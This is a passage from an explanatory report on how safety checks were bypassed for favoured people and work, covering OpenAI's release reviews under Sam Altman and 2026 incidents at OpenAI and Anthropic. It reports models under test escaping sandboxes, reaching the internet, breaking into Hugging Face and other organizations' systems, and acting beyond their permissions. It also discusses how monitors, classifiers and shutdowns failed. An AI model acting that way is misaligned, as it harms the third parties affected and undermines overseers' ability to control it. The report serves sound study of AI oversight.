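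## OpenAI's release reviews and its chief executive, 2022–2024

University inspectors knew what the safety rules required, even when a professor didn't follow them. At OpenAI, colleagues sometimes relied on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to tell them which models had passed a safety review and which didn't need one. Some later said he had given them incorrect information.

Their accounts come mainly from two sources. One is a 16,000-word *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026 by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who discussed it in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The other is the trial, a few weeks later, of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Many of Altman's critics have a similar conflict of interest. The investigation drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker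 investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that both left OpenAI to found AI companies.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI builds models, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, sells products based on them. In 2021 the two companies set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) and OpenAI (2023) each described in papers for a UK government summit. Any model above agreed capability thresholds needed the safety board's approval before either company could deploy it. Staff prepared documents showing how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then ran a separate review of each product.

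On paper the review was strong, because the safety board could stop either company from deploying a model. But OpenAI could train a model without asking the board, and the thresholds for reviewing a deployment were high. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first deployment that qualified for review, so ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 on an older model, apparently didn't need approval.

OpenAI also had an ordinary board of directors, which ran its non-profit parent and could dismiss Altman. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. If she is right, the company's most important release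 bypassed both boards without anyone breaking the safety board's rules, so the failure was a coverage gap.

Neither company's paper names the members of the safety board or shows whether the people who approved releases were different from those who set the release dates. Separation of duties would require them to be different people.

### The Bing test in India

GPT-4 was the first model to need the safety board's approval, and Microsoft reportedly tested it on the public without that approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), an Indian news article about the *New Yorker* investigation, says that Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without telling users, even though OpenAI had advised against the test.

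Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later acknowledged that they had. The evidence that approval was missing comes from the investigation's interviews and documents.

Altman's role is harder to establish. According to Madhyamam, he did not mention the test at a meeting of the directors, and one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. But the same report says that OpenAI's leaders did not know of the test at the time. If that includes Altman, he may have had nothing to disclose. Someone at OpenAI must have known enough to advise against the test, so the important unknown is when Altman learned of it.

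Microsoft committed the breach. The safety board's approval was supposed to bind both companies, but Microsoft ran Bing and, according to OpenAI's paper, had OpenAI's model weights. OpenAI could therefore object but probably had no practical way to stop the test. It could have demanded a consequence afterwards. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the *New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". If so, it was an unenforced finding. OpenAI's 2023 paper mentions "valuable lessons" from the safety board's review of GPT-4 but not the test in India.

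### Toner asks for the documents

The *New Yorker* investigation also reports that, at a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved several features planned for GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for the documents and learned that the safety board had not approved the most controversial features.

Toner's request was an easy and effective check. The director of the Karolinska hospital believed that Macchiarini had all his permits, and a request for copies would have shown that he had none. But directors who have to ask for proof each time will catch only the errors they suspect. If the safety board had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they would not have had to rely on Altman's word.

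The evidence for this episode is weaker than for the Indian test, because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has confirmed it and no court has ruled on it. The paperwork could prove that Altman's statement was wrong without proving that he knew it was. He might have confused approval of the model with approval of each feature, or repeated what a subordinate had told him, though either mistake would be a poor basis for releasing a product.

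### Murati checks with the lawyer

The third episode has the best evidence, because it comes from a participant under oath. In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

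Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. She later testified that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). After hearing from Kwon, she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory.

The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. McCauley named it in her testimony when she described the same false claim about the legal department. According to a report carried by Sarkari Forms, she said the launch was in India, but this probably confuses the episode with Microsoft's test the year before.

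Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. He asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume this among other facts. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. A lawyer's assumption isn't evidence, and Murati's sworn account contradicts it. Schizer's point still applies to the milder version, because a false statement about the need for a review undermines the review requirement, whatever the review would have found.

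Several people have described what happened with GPT-4 Turbo, but they may all be relying on Murati. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, wrote a long memo about Altman in 2023 that included screenshots about the model and the safety board. He said in his deposition that nearly all his evidence had come from Murati and that he hadn't checked it with others. McCauley had received Sutskever's material. If Sutskever and McCauley both got the story from Murati, directly or indirectly, their agreement with her is weaker evidence that it is true.

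Murati now runs a competing AI company, which is a reason for caution. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive, which she would be unlikely to volunteer if she were trying to ruin him. She is well placed to say what Altman and Kwon each told her. Her "no" is also a claim about what Altman believed, though, and he may have misunderstood the lawyers. A written record of the legal department's advice, if one exists, would settle much of the dispute.

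According to Murati, Altman told her that the rule didn't cover this model; he did not overrule the safety board. If she had accepted his statement, the model would have skipped review, and the records would have shown no refusal or override, only a model that the rule seemed not to cover. The model went through review because she was senior enough to question the chief executive, get an answer from the company's top lawyer and order the review. An engineer three levels below her might have had the same doubts and done nothing, like the department head at the Karolinska who thought the vice-chancellor had already made the decision.

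### The directors dismiss Altman

By late 2023 several directors doubted what Altman told them. McCauley testified that they had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Directors who meet a few times a year learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive, so they can't supervise one they don't trust. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

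On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors announced that they had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They had the legal right to do so because the non-profit parent controlled the company and investors had no vote. McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018, she believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

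The directors could fire Altman, but they couldn't stop the staff from leaving with him. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time.

If the directors had held out and the staff had carried out their threat to leave, OpenAI would have kept its name and contracts but lost almost everyone who could build a model. Those people would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could have restrained them. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had a good reason to give in. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

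The people who had supplied the evidence against Altman also changed sides. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had provided the documentation behind his dismissal, yet both signed the staff letter. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, recanted within days. Other evidence at the trial showed that Murati had been talking to Altman about his possible return while privately supporting the directors' decision.

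The letter is an imperfect measure of how much the staff trusted Altman. The dismissal had put in doubt a share sale that would have made many employees rich. Once most of their colleagues had signed, people risked little by signing and perhaps something by refusing. The directors also gave the staff almost no explanation for the dismissal. Murati, who had briefly taken over as chief executive, pressed them for a fuller one and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

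The directors might have done better if they had told employees about specific episodes, such as the unapproved GPT-4 features. They might also have started with a smaller penalty, such as barring Altman from reporting on safety reviews himself. That would have been hard to present as a coup, and almost no one would have resigned over it. Instead, the directors went straight to dismissal, the penalty that staff and investors were most likely to fight.

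The staff may also have judged Altman more accurately than the directors did, in which case the letter corrected a mistake. Either way, the directors could not make their decision last. The Karolinska hospital could bear what it lost by refusing to extend Macchiarini's post, but OpenAI's directors stood to lose nearly the whole company.

### Altman, OpenAI and the later board

OpenAI's new directors had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal, and the company published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the earlier board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The new board said it had full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

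That May, Toner repeated her criticisms in public. Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, another new director, rejected them. They cited the WilmerHale review and said Altman had been forthcoming in their own dealings with him.

These replies deserve some weight, because WilmerHale read the documents and interviewed the people involved. But its finding that a loss of trust led to the dismissal is compatible with the accounts of Toner and Murati. Directors could have stopped trusting Altman partly because he had misinformed them about safety reviews, even if no one thought a particular product was dangerous. The published summary did not address the Deployment Safety Board episodes individually. Taylor and Summers could speak about 2024, but neither was a director in 2022.

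Altman answered the *New Yorker* in a blog post on 11 April 2026, in which he admitted mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 dispute with the board (AI Directory, 2026). Avoiding conflict could innocently explain Murati's complaint that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", since a leader who dislikes confrontation may tell each colleague what that colleague wants to hear. That habit damages a safety review as much as deliberate deceit does, because the reviewers still get false information.

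Altman testified in May that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed early on for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla. He added that Musk had wanted that control to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. That may well explain why Musk sued, but his motive has no bearing on whether Murati's testimony is true.

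### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the organization's charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. The evidence about the safety board mattered mainly because it bore on Altman's credibility. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the trial depended on "who the jurors are going to believe".

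On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that he had missed a three-year limit and that the jury had not ruled on the merits of his complaint. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

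The verdict cleared OpenAI and its founders of liability but did not settle whether Altman had misled Murati, Toner or anyone else about a safety review. A verdict for Musk might not have settled this either, since jurors could have found that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose without deciding what Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, a month after Altman's return. The original version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. The chief executive made the day-to-day decisions and the board was kept informed, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

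GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of the framework. A *Washington Post* investigation, carried by the Sun Journal, found that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that the safety team had squeezed the evaluations into a single week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said that safety team members had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

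OpenAI disputed this. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, told the *Post* that a week had been enough to complete them. He had seen in April that time would be short, and had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

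The fallback is the best part of OpenAI's defence. A gatekeeper who can only approve a launch or wreck it is under great pressure to approve, and a tested alternative makes it much easier to refuse. But the plan helped only if someone recognized an alarming result in time, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. JPMorgan's model reviewers had worked under similar pressure.

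Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI later rated its overall risk as medium, the highest level the framework allowed for release. So nothing suggests that a longer testing schedule would have stopped the release. The *Post*'s account doesn't show the leaders breaking a written rule either. They set the date and left the testers to fit in whatever they could before it. The same arrangement would be much more dangerous with a model near the threshold, where two more weeks of testing could change whether it passed. The member of the preparedness team seems to have agreed, since he said staff had concluded, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

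A week of tests for catastrophic risks also gives little information about other kinds of harm. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over the death of her 24-year-old daughter. She alleges that its chatbot encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts and that Altman rushed GPT-4o to market without proper testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). If the allegations are true, the framework's tests for catastrophic risks might have missed the problem even if OpenAI had run them for months.

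Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical safety decisions. OpenAI (2024) named Altman as one of the four directors leading the committee, so the chief executive would help advise the board on whether his own company's safeguards were adequate. Fortune (2024) reported that he left the committee that September, when it also gained the power to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

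## Research models run without release safeguards, 2026

The dispute over GPT-4o was about how quickly OpenAI could test a product. Two years later, the most serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened while the companies were still training or testing the models, one of which was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The companies had switched off some of the safeguards they use on their public models, or had never applied them.

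The exemption covered a kind of work, regardless of who was doing it. No published source shows that either company exempted a particular senior researcher or executive from a safety rule, so these incidents are evidence about favoured activities and only indirectly about favoured people.

### The incidents and the missing safeguards

A public model has several protections besides its safety training. Classifiers, separate programs that look for misuse, block dangerous requests and replies. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions. When a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, OpenAI can also have an automatic reviewer check its actions. Inside the company, OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning that models write out as they work.

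| When (2026) | What happened | What was missing | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models entered three organizations' systems during tests | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Anthropic wanted to measure the models' full ability |
| By early July | OpenAI paused, then restored, staff access to a long-running model | A monitor that follows a whole session | OpenAI had built its checks for shorter tasks |
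| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Classifiers, the usual system prompt, automatic review and reasoning monitors | OpenAI wanted to measure full ability, and had put its monitors elsewhere |
| August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training | Monitoring of some training and other work with tools | OpenAI had given priority to work it thought riskier |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training again after a model reached the internet | A working automatic shutdown | The shutdown failed, and nobody had chosen to leave it off |

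In its posts about these events, each company attributes the choices to the company as a whole and doesn't name anyone who made or approved them. Outside investigators haven't identified these people either. Three people from METR, an independent evaluation group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but they were there to study what the models did.

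### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models reached the internet from a sandbox meant to keep them offline. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. An unreleased prototype did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

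OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and said it had left the deployment safeguards off on purpose, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. This was an open exemption for a type of test.

The reasoning monitors were absent because of a gap in coverage, not because the tests had to run without safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors covered most of the staff's use of coding agents and many large training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Neither document argues that a monitor would have spoiled the measurement.

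OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors. OpenAI also found that the standard ChatGPT set-up and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test.

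OpenAI had already missed several chances to act on warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to one of the hacking tests. According to OpenAI's technical account of the incident, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents were on the internet again.

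These findings went unenforced, like the inspectors' report on missing lab coats at UCLA. OpenAI has not explained the advice of 27 June, and nothing suggests that a powerful researcher demanded it. The on-call staff may have thought strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test. OpenAI later said that the leaders handling the July outage hadn't understood the significance of the agents communicating with one another, and it has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run.

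### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations. The most serious case exposed a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

Anthropic had deliberately run these tests without its usual classifiers and misuse monitoring, though the models still had their safety training. It was relying on the test environment, supplied by an outside firm called Irregular, to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. Nobody had decided to let them reach real companies.

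The earliest incidents dated from April, so the error went unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its reviewers found suspicious records. This response was much firmer than OpenAI's on 27 June, but it was also easier to make because the Hugging Face intrusion was by then public. Meta reported a similar incident in testing by Irregular, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

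### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already withdrawn one research model from its own staff. The model could work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it sometimes acted outside its permissions in ways OpenAI had not tested for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that could pause a session, and then restored limited access.

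In this case OpenAI's existing checks judged actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that added up to something nobody would have approved. The company had not switched off a safeguard that its public models had. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon took the pause as a good sign, since the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this hindered its own work. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, replied that it was bad news that this counted as good news. Both have a point, because OpenAI did restrict a tool its researchers valued, but only after the tool had misbehaved, and the company itself decided when it was safe to bring back.

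In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that the *Preparedness Framework* had committed it to pausing at that threshold. Altman gave a broader reason in an interview quoted by thezvi, saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

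The framework therefore applied to research, but only for models rated Critical. Below that level, OpenAI had much more freedom to decide how to protect its own experiments.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitors had not covered every training run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a three-week review, published by METR as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, before these changes.

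The September pause followed another escape from a sandbox. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Extending the monitoring rule to research had closed the coverage gap, and this time monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October.

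### The case for testing with safeguards off

Developers argue that they can't measure a model's abilities while a safeguard is blocking them. Suppose a model can break into 60 of 100 practice networks, and a classifier blocks 55 of those attacks. With the classifier on, the model scores 5, and its developer may conclude that the model needs little protection. But anyone who gets past the classifier or steals the model could use it to break into all 60.

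This argument is sound, and people with no product to sell accept it. The UK AI Security Institute also disabled the classifiers when it tested OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI, although those tests led to an incident of their own. Research models also lack some safeguards for a practical reason. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model still in development may not have finished its safety training, so some protections don't exist yet.

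Critics mostly object to the conditions of such tests. Forrester's *An AI security facepalm* argues that developers must prove that a test environment can contain the abilities they deliberately expose. Anthropic has largely conceded this, writing that testing without the release safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside AI companies often hadn't had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He called this "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but didn't say which ones (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan also suspected that companies' published evaluations don't reflect how they have used their models. A developer could partly address this by testing each model twice, once without restrictions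 and once with the tools and safeguards that its own staff will have.

The developers' argument justifies removing only the safeguards that change the score. A classifier changes the score by blocking attacks, but a monitor that reads the record and alerts a person doesn't, unless that person stops the run, in which case there is probably a good reason to lose the measurement. A model might behave differently if it knew about the monitor, but testers don't have to tell it. OpenAI's new rule follows this distinction in practice by requiring monitoring during evaluations while letting testers turn the classifiers off.

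The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, would leave a similar gap. It would make large developers report certain serious events, including loss of control over a model, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the duty would apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test, so a developer could argue that it did not have to report such an event. The bill was drafted before the intrusion was disclosed, which may explain the wording. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors.

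### Valued work or underestimated risk

Research may have had lighter rules because the companies valued it so highly, or because they thought it was safe. Some evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, and it said its tighter controls slowed research. Researchers who want faster results therefore have a reason to resist these measures. But no document shows anyone leaving the monitors off to save time or money.

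The companies' own accounts fit the second explanation better. The companies believed the sandboxes would contain the models, so what a model did inside one seemed to matter less. JPMorgan made a similar mistake with its Chief Investment Office, which got looser limits than the investment bank partly because it had no outside clients. The companies and JPMorgan all used a low estimate of the risk to justify weaker checks, which made it harder to find out that the estimate was wrong.

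Influential researchers benefit from such a gap even if nobody created it for them. A senior scientist who wants to run a powerful model without classifiers doesn't need a personal favour if the rules already allow it for testing. Favouritism is also harder to detect, because nobody has to overrule a refusal or skip a required signature.

### Employees' fears about unreleased models

The closest thing to evidence about executives comes from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees said they felt executives had lost touch with how severe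 the risks were.

Mills doesn't say how many of her sources worked at each company or what their jobs were, so "many employees" could mean a few dozen people or a large share of the research staff. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Her sources described a fear about future decisions, and Mills reports no case of an executive skipping a check or ordering someone else to.

Some critics think such warnings are advertising. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that they accuse both companies of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. That is a reason to be careful with claims about how powerful the models are. It is a less convincing explanation for employees' complaints about their own executives, because those complaints are not good publicity.

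OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Mills also reports a debate over whether companies should stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Anthropic already has at least one such model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a system that staff use heavily for coding and generating data, and that Anthropic has no plans to release. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but a developer's most capable models could face the fewest checks unless it reviews them before staff use them, as OpenAI now says it does. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't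 make it safe."

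## Why high performers are exempted: the cases compared with experiments

The cases range from one celebrated surgeon to a whole category of AI research. The table sets them side by side.

| Person or unit | Source of status | Gate | How the gate failed | Who knew | Who could have stopped it | What finally did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paolo Macchiarini, Karolinska | Fame from a 2008 transplant, and the vice-chancellor's backing | References, ethical review, contract renewal | Open exemption, coverage gap, unenforced finding, override | Recruiters knew of the bad references | Vice-chancellor, hospital director, clinic heads | The hospital let his post lapse; the university dismissed him after a documentary |
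| Nick Leeson, Barings | Reported profits, which were false | Separation of trading from record-keeping | Concealed breach, unenforced finding | Auditors and managers knew he ran both offices | Managers in Singapore and London | Losses that sank the bank |
| Chief Investment Office, JPMorgan | Years of profit, and direct access to the chief executive | Risk limits | Rewritten limit, unenforced finding | Traders, risk managers, senior executives | Drew, Hogan, Dimon | Drew halted trading as losses grew |
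| Patrick Harran, UCLA | A fast career and $3.2 million in start-up money | Safety inspection | Unenforced finding | Harran, his department head, safety officials | Harran and his superiors | A fatal fire |
| Well-funded professors at an unnamed university | Research grants | Twice-yearly inspections | Unenforced finding | The professors and safety staff | The university, by closing a laboratory | A third letter threatening closure |
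| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Position as chief executive, and staff support | Deployment Safety Board | Coverage gap (ChatGPT), unenforced finding (Microsoft's test in India), and a disputed claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review | Murati and the top lawyer, in the case of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, the directors | Murati sent GPT-4 Turbo to review; Altman's dismissal lasted five days |
| Research and testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | The value of the work | Release safeguards and monitoring | Open exemption, coverage gap, unenforced finding | Staff who ran the tests | On-call staff and company leaders | Intrusions into other organizations, then pauses |

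In every case in the table, someone reported a problem and the work went on. Most of the people who could have stopped it had something to lose by doing so. The director who ended Macchiarini's appointment at the Stockholm hospital had never sponsored him.

The cases differ in many other ways. Leeson relied on deceit for years, while JPMorgan's traders exceeded their limits in full view of their managers. Altman had formal power and Leeson had very little. Macchiarini's referees praised his surgical technique, but Leeson had no trading success. Admiration for a brilliant individual is well documented only at the Karolinska, so it can't fully explain the exemptions. Psychologists and management researchers have studied at least four other explanations.

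### Latitude earned in advance

Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed that a group's good opinion of a member works like a bank balance. A newcomer builds up credit by being good at the group's work and following its customs. Each departure from those customs uses up some credit, and the group imposes sanctions when the balance gets too low. In one of his examples, growing a beard might be disastrous for one fraternity member and hardly matter for another. He also suggested that the same departure uses up less credit for a high-status member than for a marginal one.

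Hollander reported no experiment to test this theory. It fits JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office reasonably well, since the unit had made money for years before it exceeded its limits. It fits Macchiarini less well, because the Karolinska's leniency began before he arrived in Stockholm and had any chance to follow local customs. Hollander did allow for status brought in from outside, which was the only kind Macchiarini had then.

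Two refinements in Hollander's theory help explain the OpenAI case. He thought a person has a separate balance of credit with each group, and in November 2023 Altman had apparently run out of credit with four directors while keeping plenty with the staff. Hollander also argued that leaders have less latitude over the duties of their own role. A chief executive might get away with ignoring the dress code but quickly lose the directors' trust if he misinforms them.

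In *A Double Standard When Group Members Behave Badly* (2013), Abrams, Randsley de Moura and Travaglino ran five experiments, with 623 participants in total, to test whether people forgive leaders more readily than others. In three of them, participants judged captains and ordinary players in football or netball who unexpectedly broke the rules in an important contest. Participants judged their own team's captain more favourably than an ordinary team-mate or an opposing captain who had done the same thing, and they were also more lenient in how much they wanted to punish or reward their captain.

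Another of the experiments found the same double standard in minimal groups, which researchers create for the study. This fits poorly with Hollander's account, because the leader of such a group has had almost no time to earn credit, so some of the leniency seems to come from the title of leader itself.

In the last experiment, participants applied the double standard only if they thought the leader was serving the group's interests. Two related experiments, on bribery and blackmail, found leniency towards the group's own leaders whether or not the offence served the group, so it is uncertain whether this condition holds. *A step too far* (Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues, 2014) found another limit to leniency, with people becoming less forgiving when a leader's offence was racism.

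If the condition holds, it offers little protection at a safety gate, because almost anyone who wants to get past one can claim to be serving the group. Macchiarini said he was saving patients, and the traders said they were hedging the bank's loans.

### Fear of losing output

A manager who feels no goodwill towards a star may still hesitate to enforce a rule, because the star might leave or stop producing. Quade, Greenbaum and Petrenko (2016), in *I don't want to be near you, unless…*, examined whether good performance softens the reaction to unethical behaviour at work. Their three field studies covered more than 1,000 people and used ratings from more than one source. In one study, they also took measurements at different times and adjusted for the employee's general tendency towards negative moods and for the ethical climate of the workplace.

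Unethical employees had more conflict with colleagues, who in turn tended to ostracize them. Both effects were weaker when the employee performed well. Quade and colleagues argue that high performance gives people a motive to overlook the moral violation.

However, choosing not to ostracize someone is very different from waiving a safety check for them. A risk officer can eat lunch with a trader and still refuse to approve his trade. The studies also surveyed existing workplaces, so something else about high performers, such as charm, could explain part of the result.

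More direct evidence comes from a survey of 103 supervisors and 582 of their subordinates, and from an experiment that varied a subordinate's competence and how much the supervisor depended on them. Supervisors were more lenient about misconduct by competent subordinates, mainly because they had better working relationships with them. The effect was stronger when the supervisor depended more on the subordinate.

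That last result fits the cases better than a general respect for talent does. In the university inspections, a professor's funding mattered more than tenure. A former clinic head at the Karolinska listed what the hospital would lose if Macchiarini left, and Barings' auditors wanted to keep Leeson for as long as possible.

At JPMorgan the feared loss was money, and nobody wrote that Iksil might resign. Selling the swaps to get back under the limit would have cost a lot at once.

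Good performance can also attract hostility. Baylor University's *Feelings of Ethical Superiority Can Lead to Workplace Ostracism, Social Undermining* describes research by Quade, Greenbaum and others in which some employees undermined or ostracized a co-worker who outperformed them but whom they considered less ethical than themselves. A star who breaks rules may therefore be unpopular with rivals, who have their own reasons to report him, even if his boss does not punish him.

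### A liking for moderate rule-breakers

Managers might prefer people who bend rules. Wakeman, Yang and Moore, in *A (Bounded) Preference for Rule Breakers*, mention Kweku Adoboli, a trader whose unauthorized dealing cost the Swiss bank UBS $2.3 billion. His supervisors knew he was breaking rules, yet they praised and promoted him, and his pay tripled in the year before his arrest.

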